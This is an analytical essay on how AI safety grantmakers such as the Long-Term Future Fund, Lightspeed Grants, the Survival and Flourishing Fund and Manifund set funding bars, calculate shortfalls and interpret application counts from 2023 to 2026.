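Since taking its new name, Coefficient Giving has given no number for its bar, but its staff have made clear that a project can be worthwhile and still fall below it. In a May 2026 discussion of its *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a reader named five organisations that he thought could use another $10 million well and asked why they still lacked money. One reason a Coefficient Giving grantmaker gave, speaking of good organisations in general, was that some of the extra work would do net good, but too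 little per dollar.

Later that year, in Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), the head of this grantmaking expected to keep turning down many proposals, "even good ones", so that staff could concentrate on the most important. The organisation's commitments to technical AI safety, security and building up the field were then on course to exceed $1 billion for the year, up from $168 million in 2024. It was also encouraging its strongest grantees to expand and helping to create new groups, so there may also have been more projects above the old bar, and the increase in funding doesn't by itself show that the bar fell.

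### Reasons for raising a bar

A funder's bar can therefore rise while its budget stays the same, if the number of good applicants grows. This was part of the LTFF's difficulty. In 2023 it had enough applications above 2.0 to spend $7.5 million in six months, more than it had ever had when 2.0 was the actual threshold.

A funder can also become stricter about one subject because others have begun to pay for it. The LTFF did this with mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a model produces its answers, step by step. Zhang and colleagues said the subject had become less neglected outside the fund, partly through the success of the fund's own grantees. One of them, Logan Smith, had received $40,000 every six months for two years, and his team had published a method for finding interpretable patterns inside language models around the same time as the AI company Anthropic published similar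 work. Zhang believed that Anthropic had since hired some of the independent researchers the fund supported. The managers wanted to encourage other kinds of technical research, so they raised the bar for interpretability by what they called a mild or moderate amount.

An interpretability researcher whom the LTFF rejected after this change might have been accepted a year earlier. But the managers raised this bar because they expected such people to have other sources of money or jobs, so counting the project as unfunded would require evidence that those sources had refused it too. In the wider increase of 2022, by contrast, the LTFF became stricter because money elsewhere had disappeared, so the people it turned away had fewer places to go.

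A fund can apply different bars to different subjects without announcing it. The lowest tier of the August 2023 post included $4,000 for an expert to spend three weeks with a biosecurity organisation, with a note that some managers and advisers would oppose any biosecurity grant if the fund had only $100,000.

### How far to trust the numbers

The LTFF's scores are less precise for applications far from the funding bar, and this becomes a greater problem when the bar moves. An application that scored 3.0 when the bar was 2.5 may have seemed safe, so nobody had much reason to ask whether 2.8 would have been more accurate. Once the bar is 2.9, that difference decides whether the application is funded. The fund's estimate of the cost of setting the bar at 2.5 or 2.0 is sounder than any ranking it could give of projects within its first or last tier.

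The 28% figure also assumes that the managers' ratings stayed consistent, as the chair said when she gave it. They may not have, because managers came and went and most applications had very few scorers. Managers who are asked whether a project should pass may also unintentionally adjust their scores to the bar. Someone who gave a favourite project 2.6 when it needed 2.5 may give a similar one 3.0 when it needs 2.9. If all the managers had done this, the threshold could have risen by 0.9 without excluding anyone. The number of grants fell by about a third, so that clearly did not happen, but some drift of this kind would make the rise look larger than it was in practice.

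Different funders' numbers are not comparable. The LTFF averaged its managers' scores for each application, while Open Philanthropy ranked past grants against each other and told its staff to fund anything that seemed at least as good as the weakest grants in the fourth tier. Staff who knew those grants could apply the rule, but outsiders could not because Open Philanthropy did not publish the list. Several grantees offered to let their own tiers be published, but other readers feared that people would treat a tier as a verdict on a whole organisation, when it applied to a single grant or even to the second million dollars of one.

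Descriptions of marginal projects are more useful than scores for comparing funders' bars. In November 2023, the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) published descriptions of projects it had narrowly rejected and invited staff at other grantmaking organisations to get in touch if they thought these were better or worse than their own weakest grants. Parikh did not have a good sense of which established organisations were also dropping good projects for lack of money. He was considering spending part of the next four months finding out what they would do with more funding, and whether the LTFF should fund them instead of individuals.

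## How a fund calculates its shortfall

After setting its bar and estimating the cost of funding everything above it, a funder must forecast its income to calculate its shortfall. The LTFF published its full calculation at the end of August 2023 in a fundraising appeal by Linchuan Zhang, who posts as Linch (Linch, 2023). He and Caleb Parikh were raising money for the LTFF and its sister fund, the EA Infrastructure Fund, which pays for projects to build the effective altruism movement. Both funds' forecasts depended on a new arrangement with Open Philanthropy.

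### Open Philanthropy's match

Open Philanthropy was a large donor to the Long-Term Future Fund and provided 84% of the Infrastructure Fund's money in 2022. It also employed the chairs of both funds, and their supervisor at Open Philanthropy sat on the board of EA Funds' parent charity. After FTX collapsed, Parikh and Open Philanthropy both wanted EA Funds to be visibly independent. Around the start of August 2023, the Long-Term Future Fund announced that the two chairs would step down and Open Philanthropy would stop making fixed grants. For six months, Open Philanthropy would instead add $2 to every $1 from other donors, up to $3.5 million for each fund.

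Under the old arrangement, an extra dollar from the public might have led Open Philanthropy to give a dollar less. The match reduced that risk but did not bring new money into the field. Claire Zabel, the supervisor on the board, said that Open Philanthropy would probably have spent the matching money on other longtermist grants. The value of the match to a donor depends on how good those grants would have been. Zhang gave two examples in the comments on EA Funds' appeal, *LTFF and EAIF are unusually funding-constrained right now*. If a dollar from Open Philanthropy normally does 90% as much good as a dollar from the LTFF, moving two of them to the LTFF adds only 20 cents of value, so a matched dollar is worth 1.2 unmatched ones. If it does 10% as much good, a matched dollar is worth 2.8.

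Zabel also warned donors not to treat the match as a strong endorsement of the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF). One reader thought the match might be closer to a farewell grant, because Open Philanthropy had just raised its own bar and perhaps no longer thought the LTFF met it. Another asked why Open Philanthropy didn't fund the LTFF's best applicants itself. Asya Bergal, who worked for both organisations, replied in an LTFF question session that only about 10% of the fund's higher-rated applicants had also applied to Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy had no open application for technical AI safety research and only one full-time grantmaker for the subject. She therefore advised against assuming that a project was poor value just because Open Philanthropy had not funded it.

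### The calculation line by line

The table shows the LTFF's figures for the following six months.

| Item | Amount | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Grants | $6.0M | $1M a month, at the bar of 2.5 |
| Operations | $0.2M | the LTFF's share of EA Funds' running costs |
| **Money wanted** | **$6.2M** | |
| Donations expected | $0.7M | past trends |
| Match on those donations | $1.4M | $2 for every $1 |
| **Money expected** | **$2.1M** | |
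| **Shortfall** | **$4.1M** | $6.2M − $2.1M |

The largest item, $1 million a month for grants, matched the fund's recent spending. *Long Term Future Fund April 2023 grant recommendations* (2023) reports that the fund spent an average of about that much per month in March, April and May 2023 to maintain its bar. At that rate, six months of grants would cost $6 million. But in its August post on marginal grants, the fund estimated that funding everything above the same bar for six months would cost roughly $5 million, and set that as its target. Neither post explains the difference.

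The operations item is small but questionable. At the time, the LTFF told donors that all their money went to grantees and that it raised money for its running costs separately. Zhang wanted donors to start paying these costs directly, but EA Funds had not yet decided to do this.

The calculation also leaves out the fund's reserve, which the appeal does not mention. The LTFF had $992,870 in reserve on 3 July, and subtracting that would have reduced the shortfall to about $3.1 million. The fund may already have promised some of this money, since at the end of April it had approved $0.84 million more in grants than it had paid.

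### How the cap raised the request

Open Philanthropy capped its match at $3.5 million. Without the cap, donors could have closed the $4.1 million gap with about $1.4 million. The $0.7 million in donations that the fund already expected would use up $1.4 million of the match, leaving $2.1 million. Another $1.05 million in donations would claim the rest of the match and bring in $3.15 million in total. Donors would then have to give the remaining $0.95 million unmatched. The LTFF therefore asked for $1.05 million + $0.95 million = $2 million on top of the expected donations.

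Parikh missed this in the first version of the calculation, which he published with the news about Open Philanthropy. He put the shortfall at $3.84 million and estimated that another $1.27 million from donors would cover it. Together with the $0.72 million he already expected, those donations would have required almost $4 million from Open Philanthropy, about half a million more than it had offered.

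The choice of bar made a much larger difference. The next table shows the shortfall at the different bars for which the LTFF published budgets, calculated by the same method and with the same operations and expected income.

| Bar | Six months of grants | Shortfall | Extra donations needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.9 | between $1M and $5M | between nothing and $3.1M | up to $1.0M |
| 2.5, from the post on marginal grants | $5.0M | $3.1M | $1.0M |
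| 2.5, from the appeal | $6.0M | $4.1M | $2.0M |
| 2.0 | $7.5M | $5.6M | $3.5M |

Raising the bar from 2.0 to 2.5 cuts the shortfall by almost half, a larger percentage than it cuts the cost of grants, because expected income stays the same. It also cuts the request to donors by about 70%, because they no longer have to give much beyond the cap. A donor who thought projects scoring between 2.0 and 2.5 deserved funding could fairly say the LTFF was asking for too little. At the bar of 2.9 that the managers were actually using, the fund might have had no shortfall.

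### What the managers would vouch for

The appeal quoted two managers, who both gave figures below $4.1 million. Oliver Habryka considered the next $1.3 million, counting the match, among the best opportunities he had seen as a grantmaker. Many of the applications it would fund came from people who had just finished SERI MATS, a research training programme, and needed money soon to continue the work they had begun there. But Habryka had reservations about the LTFF and its future, had not been publicly raising money for it, and was unsure about the value of anything beyond about $2 million. If that figure also included the match, he was confident about only about half the shortfall.

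Lawrence Chan, a new guest manager, had read a batch of AI safety applications and wanted to fund a third to a half of them. He thought the LTFF could use another $2 million to $3 million. In the eleven months from May 2023, the fund accepted 23.7% of the applications it fully evaluated. If Chan's batch was typical, following his preferences would have meant making 1.4 to 2.1 times as many grants. But the batch may not have been typical, since Habryka thought the MATS applications were better than usual. A project also needed good scores from Chan's colleagues.

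EA Funds chose both statements for a fundraising appeal, so they are not a neutral sample of the managers' views. Habryka's is more convincing because it includes doubts that a fundraiser would normally leave out.

### A cash-flow problem or a lasting shortage

A fund with a cash-flow problem expects to receive enough money, but too late for its current applications, while a fund with a lasting shortage expects to keep rejecting good projects. A loan can solve the first problem but only postpones the second.

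Parikh guessed that $100 in August would be as useful to the LTFF as $140 three months later, because good applications were unusually plentiful, he expected to hear from some large donors later in the year, and people give more in December. He also guessed that $100 in August would be as useful as $350 in six months, after donation matching had ended. The two guesses are somewhat inconsistent. With the match, $100 given in August brought in $300, so the second guess implies that the fund would need only about 17% more money after six months to do as much good, whereas the first implies that it would need 40% more after three months. Parikh described both guesses as mostly gut impressions.

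One reader doubted that money could lose value so quickly, because if it did, a fund should be borrowing. He suggested that the LTFF borrow $300,000 against its year-end donations, or pay applicants half their stipends immediately and the rest in three months. The managers replied that short grants would leave researchers looking for jobs and drive some into universities or companies. They were willing to borrow against a firm promise from a large donor, but not against donations they hoped for.

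Zhang thought that an ordinary year-end appeal might raise $1 million to $2 million, or $3 million to $5.5 million with the match, which would be about half to nine-tenths of the $6.2 million the fund wanted. The official forecast of $0.7 million extrapolated from past donations and did not allow for such an appeal. Much of the published shortfall was therefore probably a matter of timing, although people who needed an answer in September would still have had to wait. Zhang wasn't sure of his forecast. If the August appeal failed, he would have to doubt that a later one would work.

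He also pointed out that the case for giving immediately was strongest if the drop in donations was temporary. If it was permanent, a dollar would be about as useful next year as now. In that case, he thought the LTFF should seriously consider shrinking or closing.

### What came in, and what went out

By 13 September, the LTFF had about $1.1 million in donations and very firm promises, or $3.3 million with the match. This was enough to spend $550,000 a month for six months, which would pay for everything in the $1 million tier of the August post and about half of the $5 million tier. Zhang wrote that the fund was no longer very short of money for that period, though it could still make good grants with more.

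The LTFF was still $2.9 million short of the $6.2 million it wanted, so Zhang cannot have been judging the shortage by the size of the gap alone. Two weeks earlier, he had said that the value of extra money fell sharply as the fund received more. The first $3.3 million would go to the highest-scoring projects, and the missing money would have gone to weaker ones. A gap of the same size can therefore be urgent or fairly unimportant, depending on which projects go unfunded.

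Money was still an obstacle in November, when the LTFF published its list of narrow rejections. On 21 December, with more than a month of the matching period left, Zhang reported that donors had used up the match. This took $1.75 million in donations and brought the total to at least $5.25 million, so the appeal and the usual December giving had together met about 85% of the original target.

But the fund did not keep up its spring pace of $1 million a month. Zhang and colleagues reported $6.29 million in grants for May 2023 to March 2024, an average of $0.57 million a month, even counting grants approved but not paid. The higher bar accounts for part of the difference, and some of the December money probably went out after March. There may also have been fewer projects above 2.5 than the appeal had assumed, in which case the shortfall estimate was too high from the start, or the managers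 may not have been able to assess them fast enough.

### The Infrastructure Fund's changing shortage

The EA Infrastructure Fund used the same method in August 2023. It wanted to spend $0.8 million a month on grants, an estimate based on how much of its past spending would have met Open Philanthropy's bar for community building. Zhang had not checked this estimate with Open Philanthropy. After adding operating costs and subtracting expected income, the fund's shortfall was $3.8 million. Donors responded much less generously than they did to the LTFF, and by 21 December they had used only $1.3 million of the match. This implies that the fund raised about $2 million in total, against the $5 million it wanted.

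The shortage had disappeared by November 2024, when *EAIF isn't currently funding constrained* (hbesceli, 2024) reported that the fund had $3.3 million available and expected to make only $1.4 million in grants that year. At the rate it had planned in 2023, it would have spent $9.6 million. More money would not have changed its immediate decisions. The bar was higher than in previous years, almost all the applications were for small projects, and the fund had mostly waited for people to apply.

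A reader found it odd that EA Poland, a national effective altruism group, was short of money when the Infrastructure Fund was not. hbesceli replied that the fund often rejected projects that seemed to do good, because the money could do more good in other areas.

By May 2025 the position had changed again. The EA Infrastructure Fund expected to make more grants if it received more money, and had raised its bar slightly. Some established organisations had sought its funding because Open Philanthropy had withdrawn from their areas. One of them, whose alumni had published alignment papers at leading AI conferences, received $393,510, more than a quarter of what the fund had expected to grant in all of 2024. The fund's staff had also spent less than a week of working time looking for promising applicants. If so little effort helped turn a surplus into a shortage, the surplus was poor evidence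 that the movement lacked good projects. The fund similarly explained that whether it is short of money depends mainly on its reserves and on who has applied.

*Marginal funding at EAIF* (2025) estimated that the EA Infrastructure Fund would make $2.8 million in grants that year and have $0.9 million left. To grant the same amount in 2026, the fund would need another $1.9 million. This calculation subtracts the fund's savings, which the 2023 appeal did not, but it doesn't subtract expected donations. Its target is the previous year's spending rather than a funding bar, so it estimates the cost of continuing at the same pace, not of funding all the good projects.

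### A case for the LTFF without a calculation

In late 2024, the Long-Term Future Fund argued, without relying on a funding bar or a forecast, that the field needed a funder willing to support early-stage safety researchers outside the big AI companies, help talented people change careers, back unusual projects quickly, and remain independent of those companies. No other organisation did all of this at scale. Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants tended to be in the high hundreds of thousands of dollars or more, Schmidt Futures excluded research on catastrophic risks from its AI safety programme, and several other schemes had been short-lived. On Manifund, no funder was obliged to look at a given proposal.

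The LTFF thought this work required well over $1 million a year. At typical stipends of about $100,000, $1 million pays for ten years of one person's work. That would support roughly five to ten people training for a career change and two to five established independent researchers. The LTFF was estimating the smallest useful size for such a fund, so its figure isn't comparable with the $12 million a year that the 2023 target implied.

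The claim that a whole type of work lacks support is the broadest of those about unfunded projects. The comparison with other funders is reasonable evidence for it, but does not establish how many good applicants there were or whether $1 million would do more good at the LTFF than elsewhere. The LTFF acknowledged that a full case would need cost-effectiveness estimates and comparisons with other uses of the money. A reader who liked the argument still wondered whether the LTFF should leave most early-career grants to Open Philanthropy and concentrate on work Open Philanthropy would not fund.

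The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) had hoped others would take over some of its functions but doubted they would do so soon. When it closed in August 2026, it said other grantmakers had set up large programmes for technical safety research, career changes, policy and building up the field. It still gave about $0.9 million of its remaining money to its successor, partly so that individuals with early-stage projects could apply at any time without an introduction.

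## Counting applications and requested money in open calls

The LTFF estimated its shortfall from its managers' scores, which outsiders could not see. Most claims about unfunded projects start from simpler figures, the number of applicants and the amount they requested, which a funder can announce soon after a call closes. Lightspeed Grants disclosed both in 2023, and its organiser estimated that little more than a tenth of the requested money was worth giving.

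### Lightspeed's 600 requests

Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit behind the forum LessWrong, opened the Lightspeed round in June 2023 with a $5 million budget, funded mainly by Jaan Tallinn. Individuals, charities and projects without a charitable sponsor had 30 days to request between $5,000 and $5 million, so a single applicant could request the entire budget. Oliver Habryka, the LTFF manager who ran the round, thought the form should take one to two hours. In a comment on *Launching Lightspeed Grants (Apply by July 6th)* (2023), he predicted he would very likely get more good applications than he could fund.

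There were about 600 requests, roughly as many as the LTFF had been receiving every seven months. Each request had a default and a maximum amount. The defaults totaled about $150 million, an average of $250,000 per request, and the maximums totaled about $350 million. Habryka described the distribution of sizes as somewhat heavy-tailed, meaning that a minority of large requests made up much of the total.

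He then identified $15 million to $20 million in grants that he would have made at the bar he had used in earlier SFF rounds and at the LTFF. He guessed that with more time he would have found another $5 million to $10 million of the same quality. The grants he identified amount to 10% to 13% of the default requests, or 13% to 20% if the guessed amount is included.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) ran its own round at the same time and published Lightspeed's results alongside its own. Its table shows 95 Lightspeed grants worth $9.62 million, near the top of the $5 million to $10 million that Habryka had expected to distribute. This total may be incomplete because it covers only Tallinn's money, and the SFF calls him the round's largest funder, which suggests that there were others. However, about $0.45 million of it was for four organisations that had already received at least that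 much in Speculation Grants, the SFF's fast advance payments, so Lightspeed did not have to pay it again. The round therefore gave away at least $9.2 million and possibly a good deal more.

### Three measures of the gap

The next table compares these measures of demand with the budget that Lightspeed announced and with the amount in the SFF's table.

| Measure of demand | Amount | Gap against $5M | Gap against $9.6M |
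|---|---|---|---|
| All requests, maximum size | $350M | $345M | $340M |
| All requests, default size | $150M | $145M | $140M |
| Judged good, including what more time might have found | $20M–$30M | $15M–$25M | $10M–$20M |
| Judged good | $15M–$20M | $10M–$15M | $5M–$10M |

The largest gap is more than 60 times the smallest, although all describe the same 600 requests. Only the last two rows measure a funding gap, because only they depend on a bar. Habryka's bar came from earlier years, so it did not vary with Lightspeed's cash. But he never put a number on it, and it may have been lower than other funders' bars by then, since the LTFF had raised its own the previous autumn.

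The smallest estimate of the gap, $5 million to $10 million, is also right only if every Lightspeed grant went to a project on Habryka's list. He was one of about five evaluators, and the S-process is designed to fund projects that at least one evaluator is excited about. If only half the money went to projects he would have chosen, $10 million to $15 million of the grants he wanted remained unfunded. However, some applicants got their money from the SFF, which makes the gap smaller. The SFF had a similar pool of applicants and set its amounts after Lightspeed did. Timaeus, a research group, received $29,400 from Lightspeed and $426,000 from the SFF.

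Habryka wanted more donors to join Lightspeed, so he had a reason to make the need look large. His estimate is still strong evidence about 2023, because he had read the applications, compared them with a standard he had used for years, and excluded about seven-eighths of the money that a fundraiser could have called unmet need.

### The 3% that was a share of dollars

An applicant who publicly described Lightspeed's rejection email wrote that the round could fund only about 3% of applications. This matches the share of requested money that the budget could cover, since $5 million is 3.3% of $150 million. The round would also have funded that share of applications if it had made 20 grants at the average request of $250,000.

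Lightspeed made almost five times as many grants. It funded about 16% of requests, making 95 grants with a mean of $101,000 and a median of $55,000. The larger budget explains only part of the difference. Lightspeed awarded its grants in two tranches, and the first, which at $5.7 million was close to the original budget, already reached 68 recipients, or 11% of requests.

An evaluator can fund more projects with the same budget by choosing cheap ones or by paying for part of an expensive one. The SFF's table doesn't list the amounts originally requested, so readers can't tell from it how much Lightspeed did either. Some of the 95 recipients may have received far too little to carry out their plans, but they would still be counted as successes in a tally of grants.

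Applicants act on such figures. In 2023, one alignment researcher described starting a project without a grant after overestimating the chance of getting one, and asked funders to publish short, regular updates on their finances. Someone who reads 3% as the chance of success could underestimate their odds and not apply.

### Announced budgets are flexible

Lightspeed's payout also shows that subtracting an announced budget from the money requested can misstate how much went unfunded. Its funders could change how much they gave after seeing the evaluations, and Tallinn's contribution alone was nearly twice the announced $5 million.

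S-process rounds often exceed their funding estimates. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* compares the money distributed in each round with the estimate published beforehand. Both 2021 rounds and the first 2022 round fell within their estimates. The next round distributed $10 million against an estimate of $8 million, and the first 2023 round distributed $21 million against an estimate of $10 million. The main 2024 round reached $19.86 million, above its estimate of $5 million to $15 million. The fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) reports that the 2025 round recommended $34.33 million, above its estimate of $10 million to $20 million.

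Calculating the 2025 gap from the published estimate would have overstated it by at least $14 million. However, not all of the $34.33 million was certain to reach the applicants, because about $9.7 million of it was matching pledges, which organisations can collect only if they raise money from other donors.

The overruns are also evidence that evaluators kept finding more good projects than Tallinn had planned for, but this evidence is weak because he may simply have had more to give. Reports from evaluators help, especially when the same person took part in several rounds. In *Thoughts on the Survival and Flourishing Fund 2024 Round*, Zvi (2024) recalled that in 2021 he saw few great opportunities and could give to everything he thought deserved it. In 2024 there were more than twice as many applications, their quality was consistently higher, and he knew his budget would run out before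 he had funded all the ones he was most enthusiastic about. The SFF had distributed $19.4 million over the two rounds of 2021, almost the same as in the main round of 2024. In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* (2025), he reported still more high-quality applications the following year, many from organisations growing faster than the fund could support.

Part of this change comes from differences in the procedure and the evaluator. Between 2021 and 2024, the SFF began to filter applications before the main evaluators saw them. Zvi also became more worried that little time was left to influence AI, so he wanted to spend faster. The rise in the number of great applications partly depends on his outlook, though the rise in the total number does not.

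### What another $15 million would buy

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) comes closer to measuring fundable requests. It shows how another $5 million or $15 million would have been divided according to the evaluators' rankings. With the larger sum, the nonprofit METR, which tests the abilities of advanced models, would have received another $1.21 million and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio another $950,000. The list's 55 entries total $14.2 million rather than the full $15 million because the fund left out most of the smallest amounts.

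The $5 million list is the more reliable of the two because Tallinn had already specified how he would divide that much extra money among the evaluators. For the next $10 million, the SFF extrapolated from the preferences he had stated for the round.

Neither sum measures a funding gap, because the SFF picked $5 million and $15 million as round numbers, and the algorithm would have allocated larger sums as long as the evaluators gave further grants any value. A donor can conclude that the evaluators saw some use for another $15 million, but not that $15 million would have paid for everything above a funding bar. The list is still more useful than a total of requests, because it identifies the organisations and ranks them by priority.

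### Counts from later calls

The largest count since Lightspeed comes from the Alignment Project, a fund that the UK government's AI Security Institute started in July 2025 with other governments, companies and charities. The institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101 and funded 60, at most 7.5% of the applications. The fund had grown from just over £15 million at launch to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI.

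The announcement does not give the total amount requested. The awards ranged from £50,000 to £1 million. If all 800 requests fell within that range, they totalled between £40 million and £800 million, which is too wide a range to be useful. The shortlist allows a better estimate. If the 41 shortlisted projects that missed out had each cost as much as the average award, about £450,000, funding them all would have taken another £18 million. The cost of funding all the good projects could be lower, because expert reviewers may have found serious faults in some of the 41, or higher, because the institute may have rejected other good projects earlier to keep the shortlist manageable.

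The announcement promised another round the following summer. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* now says a similar programme in 2026 is unlikely, so applicants who narrowly missed funding can't count on another chance to apply.

ACX Grants, a programme run by the blogger Scott Alexander, had almost as many applications with a much smaller budget. *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025) reports 654 applications and 42 grants, a success rate of 6.4%. But the programme accepts almost any cause, and the winners included work on screwworm control, kidney donation and school air purifiers. The announcement describes 39 of the grants, worth $1.6 million. About five of these, worth $165,000, concern the safety or trustworthiness of AI. There is no breakdown by cause of the 612 unsuccessful applications, so the total is almost no evidence of demand for AI safety money.

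Alexander explained why he turned applicants down. Sometimes he did not have enough money. In other cases the evaluators could not look deeply enough into a project, had a conflict of interest, or thought a good idea did not suit the programme. He did not say how many applications he rejected for each reason, so readers cannot tell how many more a larger budget would have funded.

Large foundations have released less data on applications. In early 2025 Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* offered roughly $40 million over five months, with substantially more available if the applications were good enough. The accompanying *Open Philanthropy Technical AI Safety RFP* (2025) called it partly "an experiment to understand the demand for funding in AI safety research." Applications closed in April 2025, but no count of them appears to be public. The number of applicants, the amount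 they requested and the share that passed the bar would have been better evidence of demand than any of the figures above, because the call covered 21 areas of technical research and its budget was flexible.

### Why the SFF accepts three-quarters

The SFF's success rate looks far higher than any of these. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) counted 89 organisations that the fund recommended in 2025. The head of the organisation that runs the SFF later said that round received about 120 proposals, which implies that roughly three-quarters succeeded.

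Most rejections happened before the main round. An applicant is guaranteed a place in that round only if one of a separate group of grantmakers approves a Speculation Grant, which in 2024 had to be at least $10,000. Evaluators can add proposals without one, but more than 95% of the proposals evaluated in past rounds had received one. Zvi, who had seen the applications before and after this stage, called it a strong quality filter. The SFF does not announce how many applicants fail this stage or how much money they request.

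| Call | Applications | Funded | Share funded | Average award | Total requested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lightspeed Grants, 2023 | about 600 | 95 | 16% | $101,000 | $150M default, $350M maximum |
| Alignment Project, first round | over 800 | 60 | at most 7.5% | about £450,000 | not given |
| ACX Grants, 2025 | 654 | 42 | 6.4% | $42,000 | not given |
| SFF, 2025 | about 120, after a filter | 89 | about 74% | $386,000 | not given |

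Some calls therefore count a much larger share of their rejected applicants than others do. If the Alignment Project had counted only the applicants it shortlisted, its success rate would have been 59%. If the SFF counted everyone who filled in its form, its rate would fall, perhaps by a lot. The number of good projects that went unfunded would be the same in both cases.

Comparisons within one programme are safer as long as the procedure stays the same. The SFF had about 200 proposals after filtering in its 2026 round, two-thirds more than in 2025. Its advance estimate of funding for the three tracks of the main round rose by 40%, from $10 million–$20 million to $14 million–$28 million. Competition may have become tougher, but the final payout will be a better guide because the SFF's estimates have often been too low.

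### What raises the totals

A call can attract more applications, and larger ones, without any increase in the number of good projects. Lightspeed did several things that tend to have this effect. It kept its form short, made it highly compatible with the LTFF's so that people could reuse an application, and held weekly sessions for anyone likely to procrastinate. It asked for projects that could change humanity's long-run future but also welcomed others. It funded a study of vegan nutrition and work on the replication crisis in science, so even the 95 grants did not all go to AI safety projects.

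The number of requests was also higher than the number of separate applicants. Three of the Lightspeed grants went to projects listed under the same surname, and three more went to different teams at the Centre for Effective Altruism. Lightspeed also gave $197,659 to the LTFF, which would pass the money on to its own applicants. If any of them had also applied to Lightspeed directly, the request total included their projects twice.

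The method of evaluation can encourage applicants to ask for more. In the SFF's 2021 S-process, evaluators entered the value of the first dollar to a project, the amount at which funding should stop, and how quickly the value declined in between. Suppose an evaluator values the first dollar at 10 and lets the value fall in a straight line to zero at the amount requested. The 50,000th dollar then has a value of 5 if the applicant asks for $100,000, but 9 if the applicant asks for $500,000. A larger request for the same project therefore makes even the first $50,000 easier to get.

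Zvi pointed out this incentive after the 2021 round. In 2024 he found many organisations asking for far more than they had ever spent, and several asking for a large part of the entire round. By then the software let evaluators value the first $100,000 highly and everything after it at nothing, and he deliberately favoured modest requests. He guessed that asking for more still helped applicants on average, though less than before, and he knew of at least one evaluator with whom it had hurt them. Lightspeed's applicants faced a similar process, which is a reason to give very little weight to the $350 million total of their maximum requests.

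Making it harder to apply reduces the number of applications but may also keep good projects away. In *SFF is very suboptimal* (2026), one of the fund's 2026 evaluators called its form exceptionally long and thought it stopped some promising projects from applying. One reader, used to applications of more than 100 pages for American medical research grants, had found it easy by comparison. The SFF's operator replied that a shorter form would bring in more low-effort applications, which would compete with the careful ones for the evaluators' attention. Both effects are plausible, and neither side gave figures. If the critic is right, the SFF's 200 proposals understate the demand from good projects, whereas Lightspeed's 600 requests overstate it.

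A narrow call can avoid some of this trade-off. When Open Philanthropy invited proposals from organisations that raise money for highly effective charities, a subject outside AI safety, it received 40 applications, about as many as it had predicted. Around half were strong enough for a second stage, and it funded 11. A funder has less filtering to do when applicants know that a call is meant for them. But the count of 40 also depends on how narrowly the funder defined the call, and it doesn't measure demand for work that the call left out.

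Language models could raise the totals further by making applications quicker to write. None of the announcements discussed here includes the number of AI-written applications. The SFF's growth from 120 to 200 proposals also has other possible causes, including more organisations in the field and larger payouts in earlier rounds. A funder could test this by comparing the share of applications that pass its first reading each year. If low-effort AI-written applications caused the growth, that share should fall while the number that pass stays about the same.

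## What regranting and public proposals show

Lightspeed and the other open calls announced how many people applied, but outsiders could learn very little about the rejected projects. Funders keep rejected applications private partly for the applicants' sake. One grantmaker said he wouldn't name unsuccessful applicants without asking them first. On Manifund, by contrast, applicants post their proposals on a website where anyone can read them and see who has offered money.

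A proposal states a minimum, below which the project gets nothing, and a goal, the full amount the proposer wants. The minimum is useful because partial funding can be worthless. One volunteer with a full-time job told the organisers of a related scheme that $5,000 would make no difference to him, but that enough money to leave his job would. They advised him to ask for the smallest amount that would let him quit.

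Any donor can contribute, but much of the evidence comes from regrantors, who receive budgets from Manifund. For each of their grants, Manifund publishes the names of the regrantor and recipient, the project description, the grant's size and the regrantor's reasons. It advises people whose grants are unsuitable for publication to go to other funders.

### Demand that grows with the budget

In the mid-2023 online discussion where Habryka gave Lightspeed's totals, Manifund reported 60 requests in the previous month. It had committed $670,000 of its initial $1.9 million and guessed it could productively distribute another $1 million immediately, or $10 million in total by the end of the year.

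These guesses don't describe a funding gap, since Manifund still had about $1.2 million uncommitted and did not give a funding bar or the cost of the 60 requests. It thought such tallies were less useful for regranting than for an open call, because it could add regrantors or increase their budgets, and regrantors tend to find opportunities in proportion to the money they have. The $10 million was a forecast of what a larger group of regrantors could find.

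Two of Manifund's grants show how this happens. In October 2023, the regrantor Joel Becker paid $7,200 for five weeks of research by Rob Long, an expert on AI consciousness. According to *Regranting in 2026*, Manifund's appeal for that year's programme, Long had been unsure whether to ask for even a desk and access to AI models, and the grant let him do the research instead of applying for jobs. The largest recipient in the 2025 programme was Forethought, which studies how to manage the arrival of superintelligent AI and received $365,000 from five regrantors. The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda, who gave the most, wrote that he had asked Forethought to apply. Without regrantors, neither project might have appeared in a count of funding requests.

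If requests appear only when funding is available, good projects may have been there all along, or people may be devising projects to get the money. The quality of a regrantor's last few grants would help to distinguish these explanations, since it should fall quickly if good projects are scarce. In December 2025, Marius Hobbhahn, who leads the research organisation Apollo, gave about half of his remaining budget, $25,000, to Lightcone Infrastructure. He said that Lightcone was worth supporting, but that he had meant the money for individuals studying scheming (AI systems covertly pursuing their own aims). He may have found too few of them, though one regrantor's choice is weak evidence.

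### Manifund's figures since 2023

Manifund's *Where regrantors give* lists 331 grants worth $5.1 million since the programme began. Over three years, donors therefore gave regrantors about half of what Manifund had guessed it could use by the end of 2023. In the 2025 cycle, which ran from April 2025 to June 2026, regrantors made 146 grants worth $2.0 million from a $2.1 million budget. Spending nearly the whole budget is weak evidence of a shortage, because regrantors receive the money to give it away and don't have to meet a common bar.

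About half of these 146 grants were for roughly $5,000 or less, to cover expenses such as travel to a conference. Eight projects received more than half the money. The list also includes small grants for organ donation and for ending the culling of male chicks, so slightly less money went to AI safety than the list shows.

Manifund handles much more money than the regrantors' budgets. Its bulletin of funders lists about $5.9 million for 144 projects in 2025. An earlier edition listed 234 grants totaling nearly the same amount, probably because some projects received several grants. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, a pooled fund for urgent needs, made $1.75 million of its grants through Manifund that year, so adding the two funders' totals would count this money twice.

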